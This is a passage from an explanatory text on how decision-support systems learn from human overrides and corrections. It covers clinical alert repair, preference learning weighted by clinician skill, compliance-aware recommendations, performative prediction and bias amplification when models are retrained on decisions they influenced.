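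Some apparent aversion may be good judgement. In another experiment from the special issue, drivers for a ride-sharing platform were less likely to follow suggestions about where to find passengers if the suggestions conflicted with their own experience of a place at that time of day. A driver who knows that a street is closed on Fridays is applying the override rule, while another may be giving too much weight to a single bad evening there. In both cases, the system records only a rejected suggestion. Small changes that people make just to feel in control are equally uninformative, so the features that encourage people to use a system can also make their corrections harder to learn from.

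## How corrections are turned into changes in the system

Suppose a doctor rejects a warning that a patient's potassium is low. If the latest test result never reached the software, its designers need to fix the data. If the rule behind the warning is wrong, they need to rewrite the rule. If the software overrates the danger, they need to change how it scores the options. If the doctor misunderstood the warning, she may need help, and the advice can stay as it is. A click on "reject" looks the same in all four cases, so designers need some way to tell the cases apart.

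### What people can send back

| Response | What it reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The person went along with the advice | Whether she checked it |
| Modify | The advice was close, and how she would change it | Why she changed it |
| Reject | She did not want this option | What she preferred, unless the software records what she did next |
| Reason code | Which listed reason she picked | Any reason missing from the list |
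| Free text | Her reason in her own words | How common the problem is |
| Label | What someone thinks the correct answer is | Whether that person is right |
| Rating | How good someone thinks the advice was | How to compare raters, since one person's 4 may be another's 3 |

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) treats modification as the most informative of the three basic responses (accept, modify and reject). If a doctor changes a suggested dose from 10 mg to 5 mg, the record shows that she thought the drug was right and the dose too high. A rejection records only the option she decided against, so the software has to link it to what she did next for the same patient to complete the comparison. An acceptance may reveal almost nothing, for example when the clinician accepts 95% of all recommendations.

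Reason codes are easy to count, but the menu limits what designers can learn from them. In the kidney trial, doctors chose one of three reasons for 650 of the 742 overrides: they would repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Samal and colleagues list two other choices, a different dose and "other". None of the five meant "this advice is wrong for this patient", so a doctor who thought so had to pick "other" or a reason that didn't fit.

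Users may want to keep an alert even if they override most of its warnings, so a high override rate doesn't necessarily mean that they want less advice. One clinician interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* found false positives tolerable when the danger was more serious.

### Repairing rules and data

At Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, a student reviewing alert overrides happened to notice that some of the comments sounded frustrated. *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2018) then investigated whether such comments pointed to real faults. Of the 282 alert rules that had fired at least once over nearly two years, 120 had at least ten comments. For each of these, a reviewer compared up to 50 comments with the patients' records and the rule's logic.

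Of the 120 rules, 62 were broken, meaning they had fired at least one alert that their stated logic did not call for. Another 13 worked as written but ignored something important in the patient's chart. Together, these 75 rules made up 27% of all active rules. The true share of faulty rules may be higher, because nobody checked those with few comments. The 27% doesn't measure how many alerts were wrong, since a single misfire was enough to count a rule as broken.

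One of the broken rules warned doctors about patients who took the heart drug digoxin and had low potassium or no recent potassium test. A doctor complained, "Inappropriate warning as K is 4.3" (K is potassium). The rule was firing whenever the laboratory had entered a word instead of a number, such as "hemolyzed" for a damaged blood sample. After staff corrected the rule, it fired 474 times a week instead of 977. A model trained only on how often doctors overrode warnings might have suppressed the valid potassium warnings along with the false ones.

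Another rule recommended beta blockers for patients already taking one, carvedilol, because the drug database listed carvedilol as an "alpha/beta blocker", a class the rule left out. Fixing a rule doesn't always reduce the number of alerts. After staff excluded eye drops from a reminder about blood tests for the drug cyclosporine, the reminder fired about as often as before.

Aaron and colleagues also looked for a quick way to find faulty rules, and found that the tone and content of users' comments were more useful than their number. When they ranked rules by how often users commented, only 8 of the top 20 were faulty, while a random 20 would include about 12. Ranking them with a list of words and punctuation that suggest frustration put 16 faulty rules in the top 20. A trained classifier found 17, but someone first had to label a sample of comments by hand.

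Sometimes the fault is in the data that a rule uses. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that prompted hospital nurses to arrange suicide assessments. The alert fired on diagnoses such as depression in the patient's general list of problems, instead of on the diagnosis that had brought the patient into hospital. Retraining a model on nurses' clicks would not add the admission diagnosis to its inputs.

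Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville turned this repair work into a programme called Clickbusters, with training, support and elements of a game. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) describes its ten-step process for reviewing an alert. Participants study the alert's logic, history and acceptance rate, then read override comments and contact the people who receive it most often. After checking the medical evidence, they decide whether to fix the alert, narrow it or switch it off. They discuss the change with clinical leaders, build and test it, and monitor the results after release.

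To help participants choose alerts, the organisers gave each group of alerts a burden score, equal to the number of times its alerts fired plus ten times the number of interruptions users overrode. Flu vaccination alerts scored 106,550, while an alert about bronchiolitis in children scored 4,398. The score measures how much an alert bothers people, so it can be used to decide which alerts to review first, but participants still had to find out whether the alert was wrong.

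Before the programme, Vanderbilt's 419 alerts fired 488,425 times a week. Over two three-month rounds, participants reviewed 84 alerts and reduced weekly firings by more than 70,000, or about 15%. This before-and-after comparison had no control group and counted alerts rather than patients' results. Switching off a useful alert would also have reduced firings, so the review of medical evidence matters.

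### Learning from preferences

Developers can revise a few hundred rules by reading people's comments, but a system that scores thousands of possible actions needs to learn from responses automatically, usually through preference learning. Developers fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of options, such as two answers from a language model, then train the system to produce options that the reward model scores highly. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

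The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns a difference in scores into a probability:

*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*R*(A) − *R*(B)))

Here *R* is the score that the reward model gives each option. If A and B have equal scores, people choose A half the time. If A scores one point more, they choose it 73% of the time, and if it scores three points more, 95%. Training finds the scores that make people's actual choices most likely. For example, if 70 of 100 people choose A, the best estimate is that A scores 0.85 points more than B.

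Singh and colleagues propose treating an override as a comparison in which the clinician preferred her own plan to the recommended one. They consider overrides better evidence than ordinary ratings because the clinician is an expert, she can choose something the system never suggested, and the patient's later health may show whether she was right. The evidence on whether overrides improve decisions is more mixed than this suggests.

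All the authors work for a company, Altitude, and they developed the framework from their work with a system used by clinicians whose employers are paid partly for patients' results. The paper reports no validation and describes tests of the framework's predictions as under way.

The proposal sorts overrides into five types, each of which calls for a different response:

| Type | Why the clinician overrides | What should change | Example |
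|---|---|---|---|
| Context | She knows something about the patient that the system does not | The data the system receives | The patient tells her he has stopped taking a drug |
| Judgement | She has the same information but disagrees | The reward model | An experienced doctor rejects a heart drug because the patient's potassium is 5.6 |
| Workflow | She agrees but lacks time, staff or tools | Nothing, so the override stays out of the training data | She will counsel the patient next week |
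| Protocol | A local rule takes priority | The system's information about local rules | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval |
| Capability | She lacks the skill or confidence to follow the advice | The system's estimate of her skill, and perhaps the support it offers | A nurse practitioner has never started a patient on this drug |

Clinicians don't label their overrides this way, so the software has to infer the type. A changed dose suggests context or judgement, while a completely different plan suggests protocol or capability. The software also uses any stated reason, what skilled colleagues do in similar cases, and whether this clinician rejects the same advice for every patient or only some. Because these clues are weak, it assigns a probability to each type.

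Some of the clues could be misleading. The proposal treats repeated rejection of one kind of advice as a sign of low capability, but an expert with a well-founded objection to a drug would also repeatedly reject advice to use it. If the software classed her as unskilled, it would discount the corrections that would improve it most.

### Weighting clinicians by skill

Singh and colleagues add the clinician's skill to the Bradley–Terry formula. The probability that she prefers her own action *a′* to the recommendation *r* becomes

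*P*(*a′* preferred to *r*) = *σ*(*β*(*κ*) · [*R*(*s*, *a′*, *c*) − *R*(*s*, *r*, *c*)]), where *β*(*κ*) = *β*₀ + *β*₁*κ*

The function *σ* again converts a score difference to a probability. The variable *s* is the patient's condition, *c* is the organisational context, including how the clinic is paid, and *κ* is the clinician's skill in this area of medicine, from 0 to 1. The multiplier *β* makes a skilled clinician's choices follow the true scores more closely.

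Suppose *β*₀ is 0.5, *β*₁ is 2.5, and the clinician's alternative is one point better. A clinician with a skill of 0.2 has a multiplier of 1 and prefers the better action 73% of the time. One with a skill of 1 has a multiplier of 3 and prefers it 95% of the time. Training the reward model also gives more weight to the skilled clinician's choices.

This is meant to prevent what the paper calls suppression bias, in which a system stops giving advice that is correct but hard to follow. The paper's main example is a recommendation that primary care clinicians start heart failure patients on an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that lowers the risk of hospital admission for heart failure by about 26%. If 35 of 50 clinicians override the advice because they are unsure how to start the drug, a naive model learns to treat the advice as bad and stops giving it.

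Now suppose that 12 of the 50 clinicians are skilled at treating heart failure, and that ten of them accepted the advice, compared with five of the other 38. Overall acceptance is 30%, but among skilled clinicians it is 83%. The advice may therefore be right and the other 38 may lack the skill, in which case the clinic should help them instead of dropping the advice.

Weighting by skill doesn't guarantee this result. With these numbers, the model favours the advice only if each skilled clinician counts for more than 3.5 times as much as each of the others. If the skilled clinicians have a *κ* of 1, the others have 0.2, and *β*₁ is 1, the outcome depends on *β*₀. When *β*₀ is 0.1, the weights are 1.1 and 0.3, and the model favours the advice by 12.5 to 12.1. When *β*₀ is 0.2, the weights are 1.2 and 0.4, and the model goes against the advice by 15.6 to 14. Singh and colleagues call the framework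 "robust to suppression bias by construction", but they leave *β*₀ open, and in this example a small change to it reverses the result.

The system also estimates each clinician's skill by alternating between two steps. It first holds the reward model fixed and gives higher skill estimates to clinicians whose choices the model predicts better. It then holds the skill estimates fixed and retrains the reward model, giving more weight to clinicians with higher estimates.

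This procedure can be circular. During the first four to eight weeks, the proposal weights all overrides equally, so in the example the reward model would learn from the majority that the advice is bad. The clinicians who overrode the advice would then match the model's predictions and look skilled, while the ten experts who accepted it would look unskilled. Initial skill estimates based on credentials and experience would counteract this, but the proposal deliberately makes them weak so that new data can change them quickly.

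Singh and colleagues recognise the circularity and propose checking the finished model against patients' outcomes. If the actions it rates highest are associated with worse outcomes, the developers should reject it and start again with stronger assumptions about skill. This check is essential but difficult. Clinicians may refer their sickest patients to a cardiologist, for instance, so bad outcomes after a referral don't show that the referral was a mistake. Singh and colleagues name statistical methods for such problems but don't develop them.

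If experts share a bad habit or a prejudice, giving them more weight makes the model learn it faster than equal weights would. The framework has no safeguard against learning to treat minority patients differently without a medical reason. Once the system stops making a recommendation, no one can override it, so the new data would not show that dropping it was a mistake. Singh and colleagues suggest occasionally testing such recommendations on past cases and comparing the system's advice with guidelines.

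The proposal's most practical feature is the extra help it gives a clinician who lacks the skill. The system still recommends the drug, but it also shows the patient's kidney function and potassium, confirms that both are in the safe range, and gives a starting dose and a date for the next blood test. If the skill estimate is wrong, the mistake does fairly little harm, because an expert only sees a few lines she didn't need.

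### Learning how people respond

Designers can also use past overrides to predict future ones, without changing what the system treats as the best action. The online retailer Alibaba did this in its warehouses, where an algorithm tells workers which items to pack in which box and in what order. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which increased packing time.

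Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons workers deviate from an algorithm's instructions. In information deviations, workers use information the algorithm doesn't have to find a better solution. In complexity deviations, they are unable or unwilling to carry out the instructions exactly. For example, an algorithm that makes full use of a box's volume may produce an arrangement that is correct but awkward to pack by hand.

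The researchers trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, then adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. In a large field experiment, they randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the old one. For the targeted packages, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

This is good evidence that designers can improve instructions by learning from departures, even if some departures are not improvements themselves. But workers still moved almost a quarter of the targeted packages to larger boxes, so the redesign removed only about a fifth of the problem it was meant to fix.

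McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, observe that designers often concentrate on predicting outcomes and don't model how an algorithm affects human decisions. A compliance model fills this gap by estimating what people will do after each possible recommendation. Ma, Bastianello and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy*, write the expected loss from recommendation *r* as

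*J*(*r*) = Σ *P*(*a* | *r*) · *ℓ*(*a*)

where *ℓ*(*a*) is the loss if the person takes action *a*, and *P*(*a* | *r*) is the probability that she takes it after seeing *r*. The system should choose the recommendation with the lowest expected loss, which may not be the best action.

In one example, a car advises its driver how fast to accelerate behind another vehicle. Accelerating at 0.5 metres per second squared has the lowest loss, 0.82, and holding a steady speed has a loss of 0.89. But the simulated drivers follow advice only 45% of the time. When the system recommends accelerating at 0.5, 38.5% of them slow down at 1 instead, which has the highest loss, 1.29. When it recommends a steady speed, drivers who don't follow the advice most often accelerate at 1, which has a loss of only 0.89. The expected loss is about 1.02 for recommending the best action and 0.92 for recommending a steady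 speed, so the system does better by recommending the second-best action.

At 80% compliance, recommending the best action is only slightly better than the other recommendation. If the designers know that drivers follow advice at least 90% of the time, they can recommend the best action without collecting any data on responses, because what drivers do the other 10% of the time can't change which recommendation is better in this example.

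Ma and colleagues cite one model in which people who ignore advice follow a baseline policy and another in which they choose at random among the alternatives. Their own algorithm instead learns from records of past responses. In each round, it selects a recommendation, draws 60 records of what drivers did after receiving it, and updates its estimate of the expected loss. It favours recommendations that have a low estimated loss or little data, so that it doesn't settle on one too early. To protect drivers' privacy, the database adds random noise to each record, and the algorithm corrects for the noise on average. More noise protects drivers better but makes the final recommendation less reliable.

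Ma and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, with drivers whose responses never changed. Real drivers might notice that the car doesn't recommend what it calculates to be best, and adjust their responses. The method also assumes the losses are known. If a driver brakes because a child is about to step into the road, the model counts her as non-compliant and learns nothing about the child. Preference learning makes the opposite mistake if it treats a driver's inattention as evidence about the best speed.

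A system can also adapt too closely to its user. *From Practice to Nudge*, by Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, describes software that suggests teaching strategies as teachers plan lessons. It combines a map of strategies that teachers commonly use together with a personal map of what each teacher has done before, and the designers plan to add each teacher's responses to past suggestions. If the personal map gets too much weight, the software will mostly suggest what the teacher already does, but if it gets too little, the teacher may ignore the suggestions. The designers haven't determined the right balance, and they had planned but not yet run an experiment comparing their nudges with other kinds.

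### Adjusting within a single task

Most of these methods need many responses before the system changes. The roboticist Stefanos Nikolaidis and his colleagues studied a robot that adjusts to one person during a shared task, such as carrying a table through a doorway. The pair can turn the table in either direction. One works better, but the person may not know that and may start turning the other way.

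The robot begins by steering in the better direction. It keeps an estimate of its partner's adaptability, meaning how likely she is to switch when the robot persists. If she switches, they continue in that direction. If she resists, the estimate falls, and eventually the robot goes along with her, because insisting further would waste time and might lose her trust.

In a simplified example, half of all partners are adaptable and switch 80% of the time when the robot insists, while the other half are stubborn and switch 10% of the time. The robot's first attempt therefore has a 45% chance of success. If the partner resists, the robot lowers its estimate of the probability that she is adaptable from 50% to 18%, and the chance that a second attempt will succeed drops to 23%.

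Suppose also that the better direction is worth 5 points more than hers and that each failed attempt loses 2 points. Insisting is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 29%, so the robot should insist once and then yield. With a larger benefit or a smaller loss, it should persist longer.

When the human partner resists, the robot changes its estimate of her but not of which direction is better. This makes sense if she is resisting out of habit. But if she sees a step that the robot's sensors have missed, the robot yields for the wrong reason and will steer the next partner towards the same step.

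### Corrections that change nothing

In some systems, people's input has no effect. *Mitigating knowledge imbalance in AI-advised decision-making through collaborative user involvement* (Gomez, Unberath and Huang, 2023) tested what happens when users of such a system believe their input does have an effect. The researchers asked 28 people to identify uncommon birds with the help of a simulated AI. In one version, participants only requested its suggestion. In two others, they first described the bird's features from menus, and an animation made it look as if the AI was processing their descriptions. But the researchers had fixed every suggestion in advance, and 63% were correct.

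Participants agreed with 34% of suggestions when they had only asked for one, compared with 50% and 48% in the two versions where they had described the bird. Some of the extra agreement was beneficial, because they rejected fewer correct suggestions. But in the version where the AI also proposed which features to describe, their odds of accepting a wrong suggestion doubled. The increase in the other version was similar but not quite statistically significant.

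The participants knew little about birds and gave their input before the advice rather than correcting it afterwards, so doctors might react differently. Still, the experiment is a reason to be careful with feedback buttons that the system doesn't learn from, because they may make users more willing to accept bad advice without improving the advice.

Other corrections fail because they come without a usable reason, as more than a third of overrides did in the two Saudi hospitals. Requiring reasons can make things worse. Singh and colleagues estimate that a clinician who manages 200 patients with chronic illnesses might respond to 400–600 recommendations a week. At ten seconds each, 500 responses would take about 83 minutes. If the software requires a reason only for rejections, accepting becomes the quickest way to clear the screen, and the data will overstate how much clinicians agree. Singh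 and colleagues recommend responses that take one or two clicks, but these depend on a good menu, and the kidney alert's menu had no option for reporting bad advice.

Even a clear reason for overriding an alert may not reach anyone who can act on it. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues found in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* that many reasons described the alert as inaccurate. In others, the clinician deferred to another party, although other users often can't see what the clinician entered. A clinician who types "pharmacy to check" as her reason may believe that she has passed on the problem.

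At Partners, too, the comment box existed for audits, and doctors had entered more than 36,000 comments on the 120 rules before anyone studied them systematically. The comments averaged 25 characters, so Aaron and colleagues decided staff could read all of them. The team that maintains the alerts began receiving a daily email that listed every override comment from the previous 24 hours and highlighted the cranky ones.

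## What happens when a system retrains on decisions it influenced

The team at Partners reads users' comments and decides what to fix. Other developers skip this step and retrain a model on its users' decisions. If those users were following the model's advice, the new model learns partly from the old model's advice.

Suppose a hospital's model predicts which patients need a certain drug, and it is right for 80 patients in 100. Doctors who decide alone are right for 90 and agree with the model on 78. When the hospital starts showing them the model's answers, they accept 94 and correctly override the other six. Agreement rises from 78% to 94%, but the doctors' accuracy falls from 90% to 86% because they correct only six of the model's 20 errors.

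If the hospital treats the doctors' decisions as the correct answers, it will calculate that the model's accuracy has risen from 78% to 94%. But the model hasn't changed and is still right 80% of the time. A new model that copied the doctors' decisions perfectly would be right 86% of the time, which is better than the old model but worse than the doctors were on their own.

Suhr and colleagues report that companies building diagnostic software typically train their models on all of their doctors' diagnoses, good and bad, because finding each patient's true diagnosis often costs too much. They then test the models by how well they match those same diagnoses. Developers of human-in-the-loop systems tend to treat people as oracles who supply ground truth. Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Theory of Mind in Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that this describes people poorly even in simple tasks, partly because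 users form their own expectations of how the AI will behave.

Advice contaminates the training data only if it affects decisions and those decisions affect the data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that this feedback loop does not arise if developers add every case and its outcome to the data, regardless of what anyone decided. At Penda, the advice changed clinicians' decisions, but there was no feedback loop because nobody retrained GPT-4o on those decisions.

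### Stable models and good models

A prediction is performative when it changes the data that the model is later trained or tested on. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast would change the economy it described. A prediction can help make itself true, as when a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, which makes her more likely to watch it. It can also make itself false, as when an app predicts light traffic on a road and drivers switch to it.

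*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital. A high prediction may lead staff to take preventive action, which changes the outcome. Suppose that 30% of patients would return if staff did nothing extra, and that each percentage point of predicted risk prompts enough follow-up to lower the true rate by half a point. The first model predicts 30%, staff respond, and only 15% return. Retrained on these patients, the next model predicts 15%, staff do less follow-up, and 22.5% return. Later predictions are 22.5%, 18.75% and so on, settling at 20%, because when staff act on a prediction of 20%, 20% of patients return.

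A model that has settled in this way is performatively stable. In symbols, *D*(*θ*) is the data that appear after the hospital deploys model *θ*, and Risk(*θ*, *D*) is the model's average error on data *D*. A stable model *θ*ₛ and a performatively optimal model *θ*ₒ satisfy

*θ*ₛ = argmin Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*ₛ))

*θ*ₒ = argmin Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*))

where "argmin" means the *θ* that gives the lowest value. The stable model has the lowest error on the data that it produced itself. To find the optimal model, the hospital would have to judge every candidate on the data which that candidate would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data they generate never count against them.

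The two can differ even in the hospital example. Each patient counts as 1 if she returns and 0 if she doesn't, and the error is the average squared difference between that number and the prediction. The stable prediction of 20% has an error of 0.16. If the model instead predicted 27.5% for everyone, staff would do more follow-up, 16.25% of patients would return, and the error would be about 0.149. This prediction is too high, but its error is lower because fewer patients return, which makes outcomes easier to predict. Retraining would move the model away from this better prediction because it overstates the return rate in the new data.

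Patients benefit here only by luck. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which fits a model to people as they are, from steering, which moves people towards behaviour that lowers the model's error. A recommender, for example, could lower its error by narrowing its users' tastes. In this theory, "optimal" means optimal for the chosen measure of error, so an optimal model can still make its users worse off.

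Retraining doesn't always settle either. In the 1950s, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that some prediction will come true after publication as long as the outcome responds to predictions without sudden jumps. But retraining may not find it. In the standard theorem, which Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020, the distance to the stable model shrinks in each round by at least the factor

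*εβ* / *γ*

provided that this factor is below 1. Here *ε* measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, *β* how strongly a change in the data alters the training signal, and *γ* how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from its best fit.

In the hospital example the factor is 0.5, so the gap halves with each retraining. Now suppose that 44% of patients would return without extra care, and that each point of predicted risk lowers the true rate by 1.2 points. A prediction of 20% would still come true, but the factor is now 1.2, so the gap grows. Starting from 30%, the predictions go to 8%, 34% and 3%, and end up alternating between 0% and 44%. Staff who respond very strongly to a model can therefore make it impossible to train on the latest data alone.

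### From one model to the next

In the hospital example, the prediction changes what happens to the patient, but in many other cases advice changes only what people decide. A software recommendation doesn't change whether a patient has pneumonia, but it can change the diagnosis in her record. Suhr and colleagues adapt performative prediction to these cases by keeping the truth fixed and letting the quality of people's answers vary.

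Their model works in rounds. The company deploys a model of quality *u*, where 1 is a perfect answer. People then make decisions with its help, and the quality of those decisions is

Δ(*u*) = *u* + *δ*

where *δ* is what people add to the model's quality or take away from it. The company trains its next model on these decisions. In the simplest version, the new model copies them perfectly, so its quality is Δ(*u*), and the next round begins from there.

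Δ is a curve on a graph with the model's quality on the horizontal axis and the quality of people's decisions on the vertical axis. Where the curve is above the diagonal, people improve on the model, so retraining on their decisions produces a better model. Retraining produces a worse model where the curve is below the diagonal, because people's decisions there are worse than the model's. The process stops at a stable point, where the curve meets the diagonal and people's decisions are as good as the model's.

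The table shows two paths, made up for illustration, that begin with a model of quality 0.72. In each round, people on the first path close half of the gap between the model's quality and 0.92, while people on the second lose a tenth of the model's quality.

| Round | Model, improving path | Decisions, improving path | Model, declining path | Decisions, declining path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.648 |
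| 2 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.648 | 0.583 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.895 | 0.583 | 0.525 |

The company can't see any of these numbers because it doesn't know the correct answers. It sees only how closely its model matches people's decisions. The gap in quality between the model and those decisions shrinks on both paths, from 0.10 to 0.025 on one and from 0.072 to 0.058 on the other. If disagreement falls too, the company could read that as progress on either path.

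Suhr and colleagues prove that quality eventually reaches a stable point if people never do worse than the model, or if they never do better. Quality never falls in the first case and never rises in the second. Because quality has an upper and a lower limit, and the model ignores differences too small to matter, quality can change only a finite number of times.

A real curve may cross the diagonal several times. Suppose people improve any model that scores between 0.65 and 0.92, and make any model below 0.65 worse. A model launched at 0.70 will climb to 0.92, while one launched at 0.60 will decline, even with the same staff and training method. This is an argument for delaying a launch until the first model is good enough, though the company would need some ground truth to know when it is.

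Perfect copying is a strong assumption. If each new model kept only 95% of the quality of the decisions it learned from, decisions on the improving path would level off at about 0.88 instead of 0.92. A model could also do better than the decisions it learned from, because training on many people's answers may average out their random errors.

### The knapsack study

Suhr and colleagues used their packing puzzle, the knapsack problem, to estimate a real curve. Each participant solved ten puzzles, with three minutes per puzzle to choose from 18 items. The researchers removed 119 of the 1,408 participants for reloading the page or using the back button, which left 1,289.

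Some participants worked alone, and others saw suggestions from one of six models, whose answers averaged between 72% and 92% of the maximum value. Participants working alone reached 90.9%. Those who saw the worst model's suggestions reached 89.4%, far above the model's own 72%. This was slightly lower than the result for people working alone, but the difference could be due to chance. Those who saw the best model's suggestions reached 92.6%.

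The measured curve is therefore nearly flat. A much better model raised people's results by only about three points. If the next model copied their answers perfectly, a single round of retraining would take the company from 72% to 89%. Suhr and colleagues put the stable point at about 92%, where people no longer detectably improved on the model. This is encouraging for retraining, because a company could start with a model much worse than people and finish with one slightly better, though the gain over people working alone would be only a point or so.

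The screen showed participants the value of their own selection and of the model's. If they had always submitted whichever was higher, the stable point would have moved up. As the models improved, participants followed their suggestions more often, but when participants didn't follow a suggestion, their own answer was more likely to be worse than the model's.

The bonuses paid 2, 10 or 20 pence for each percentage point above 70% and had no detectable effect. Groups with and without a bonus averaged between 88.6% and 90%. Suhr and colleagues tested the bonuses only on people who received no suggestions, so money might still affect how carefully people check a model's advice.

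The biggest limitation is that the researchers never retrained a model on participants' answers. To save money and time, they trained all six models on optimal solutions, then joined the six results with straight lines. A model trained on human answers might make mistakes that resemble people's own and are harder for them to spot. The location of the stable point is also uncertain, because people still beat the best model, at 92%, by about half a point. On a stricter measure, the share of puzzles solved perfectly, people improved on all six models and there was no stable point in the range tested. The packing puzzle is also unusually easy to check because anyone can compare two totals, while a doctor choosing between two diagnoses has no such totals to compare.

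### How a small bias grows

Average quality can also hide a problem. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants that tested whether a bias would pass from people to a model and back.

In the main experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new groups. It labeled 65% of them "more sad".

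The size of this jump depended on how noisy the training labels were. Glickman and Sharot retrained the model on other sets of labels and measured how far it deviated from the correct 50%.

| Training labels | Share of labels that were correct | Lean towards "more sad" in the labels | Lean in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | None | 1 point |
| Correct answers with 3% switched | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
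| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random answers with a slight lean | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

The last row shows the mechanism. If the labels are random except that 53% of them are "more sad", the faces don't help predict the label, so the best strategy is to choose "more sad" every time, which matches the labels 53% of the time. When the labels are people's answers, the faces help somewhat, so the model defaults to the more common answer only part of the time.

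The model trained on participants' answers was right 66% of the time, compared with 63% for the participants, but it was about five times as biased as they were. A company that tracked only average accuracy, as in Suhr and colleagues' framework, would have seen an improvement.

Next, 50 new people judged faces with this model's help. In each trial they gave a first answer, saw the model's answer and could then change their own. They switched in 33% of cases where the model disagreed. More importantly, their first answers drifted toward "more sad", from 49.9% of the time before they worked with the model to 61.4% by the last block of trials.

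The bias did not grow when other people took the model's place. Participants who studied other people's answers chose "more sad" 54.8% of the time, and those who then saw these participants' answers showed no significant drift. The label on the answers also mattered. When the researchers labeled the model's answers as a person's, the share of "more sad" answers rose only to 55.3% by the last block. When they labeled people's answers as an AI's, it rose to 54.6%. The model's stronger bias and people's belief that they were working with an AI both seem to have contributed to the growth in bias.

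Accurate systems improved people's own judgements. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right, again answering before they saw an algorithm's estimate. With an algorithm that was always correct, the average error in their own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. With one that overestimated by about 25 points, their estimates became about 2 points more biased towards the right. Longer exposure strengthened both effects in follow-up studies with 50 people each. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although both had influenced them equally, so asking users is unlikely to reveal whether a system has biased them.

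Glickman and Sharot also tested a commercial product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. They asked it for pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed white men. After seeing such images, people became more likely to pick a white man as the probable financial manager, while people who saw abstract patterns did not.

These experiments show the steps of a feedback loop, but the faces experiment went through the loop only once. Nobody trained a second model on the last group's answers to see whether the bias would keep growing. Showing faces for half a second also produced very noisy labels, and the results with cleaner labels suggest that a model trained on reliable decisions would amplify bias much less. But some medical labels are noisy too, including the physicians' error ratings at Penda.

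### Keeping a model's influence out of its training data

The EU's AI Act has a provision on these feedback loops, but developers still have to choose a remedy, and each one has a drawback.

One option is to record the person's judgement before she sees the advice and train on that, because this piece of advice can't have affected it. Answering first may also help her decide. But it takes extra time, and the training data leaves out anything she learned from the advice. In the knapsack study, people with the best model scored 1.7 points higher than people alone, so training only on unaided answers would have lost that gain. People with the worst model scored 1.5 points lower than people alone.

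Recording people's answers before they see the AI's advice on a case doesn't remove the influence of advice they saw earlier. Glickman and Sharot's participants always answered first, yet after 300 trials their answers leaned 11 points towards "more sad", about three-quarters of the model's lean. Early judgements are probably the least influenced, so a hospital should keep the judgements its doctors made before they had the software.

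Another option is to withhold advice from a random share of cases. If doctors prescribe a drug to 70% of patients when the software recommends it and to 50% of similar patients when the recommendation is hidden, the advice accounts for about 20 percentage points. The selection has to be random. Noti and Chen's policy withholds advice where people are likely to do well alone, so it would leave the hospital with no unaided decisions on the harder cases. Even with random selection, earlier advice can influence the unaided decisions, as it can in trials that randomise by patient.

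Recent theory suggests that uninfluenced data can also help retraining settle. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, study data that respond only partly to the model. In round *t*, the data are a mixture:

*Dₜ*(*θ*) = (1 − *αₜ*) · *D*(*θ*) + *αₜ* · *Pₜ*

Here *D*(*θ*) is the part of the data that responds to the model, *Pₜ* is the part that doesn't, and *αₜ* is the share that comes from *Pₜ*. Lee and Zrnic use *Pₜ* to represent outside forces such as seasons, markets and new policies. They don't propose withholding advice, but the formula also fits a hospital that hides its predictions for a random share of patients.

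With this mixture, each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by (1 − *α*) · *εβ*/*γ*. In the hospital whose predictions swung between 0% and 44%, the original factor was 1.2. Hiding predictions for a quarter of patients reduces it to 0.9, and retraining slowly settles at a prediction of about 23%. But patients without a prediction get no extra follow-up, so 44% of them return to hospital, compared with 16% of the others. The 23% prediction is also wrong for both groups, because it matches only their combined rate.

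The part of the data that the system does not influence helps only if it is fairly steady. Lee and Zrnic simulated a lender that predicts which customers will miss a credit card payment, using data on 30,000 people. Some simulated customers changed what they could about themselves to get a better score, while the rest did not respond to the model. A larger unresponsive group helped retraining track the stable model when that group stayed the same, but made retraining worse when the group changed at random in every round, because each new model was fitted to the previous round's customers. A sudden change of staff or a new disease could have a similar effect in a hospital.

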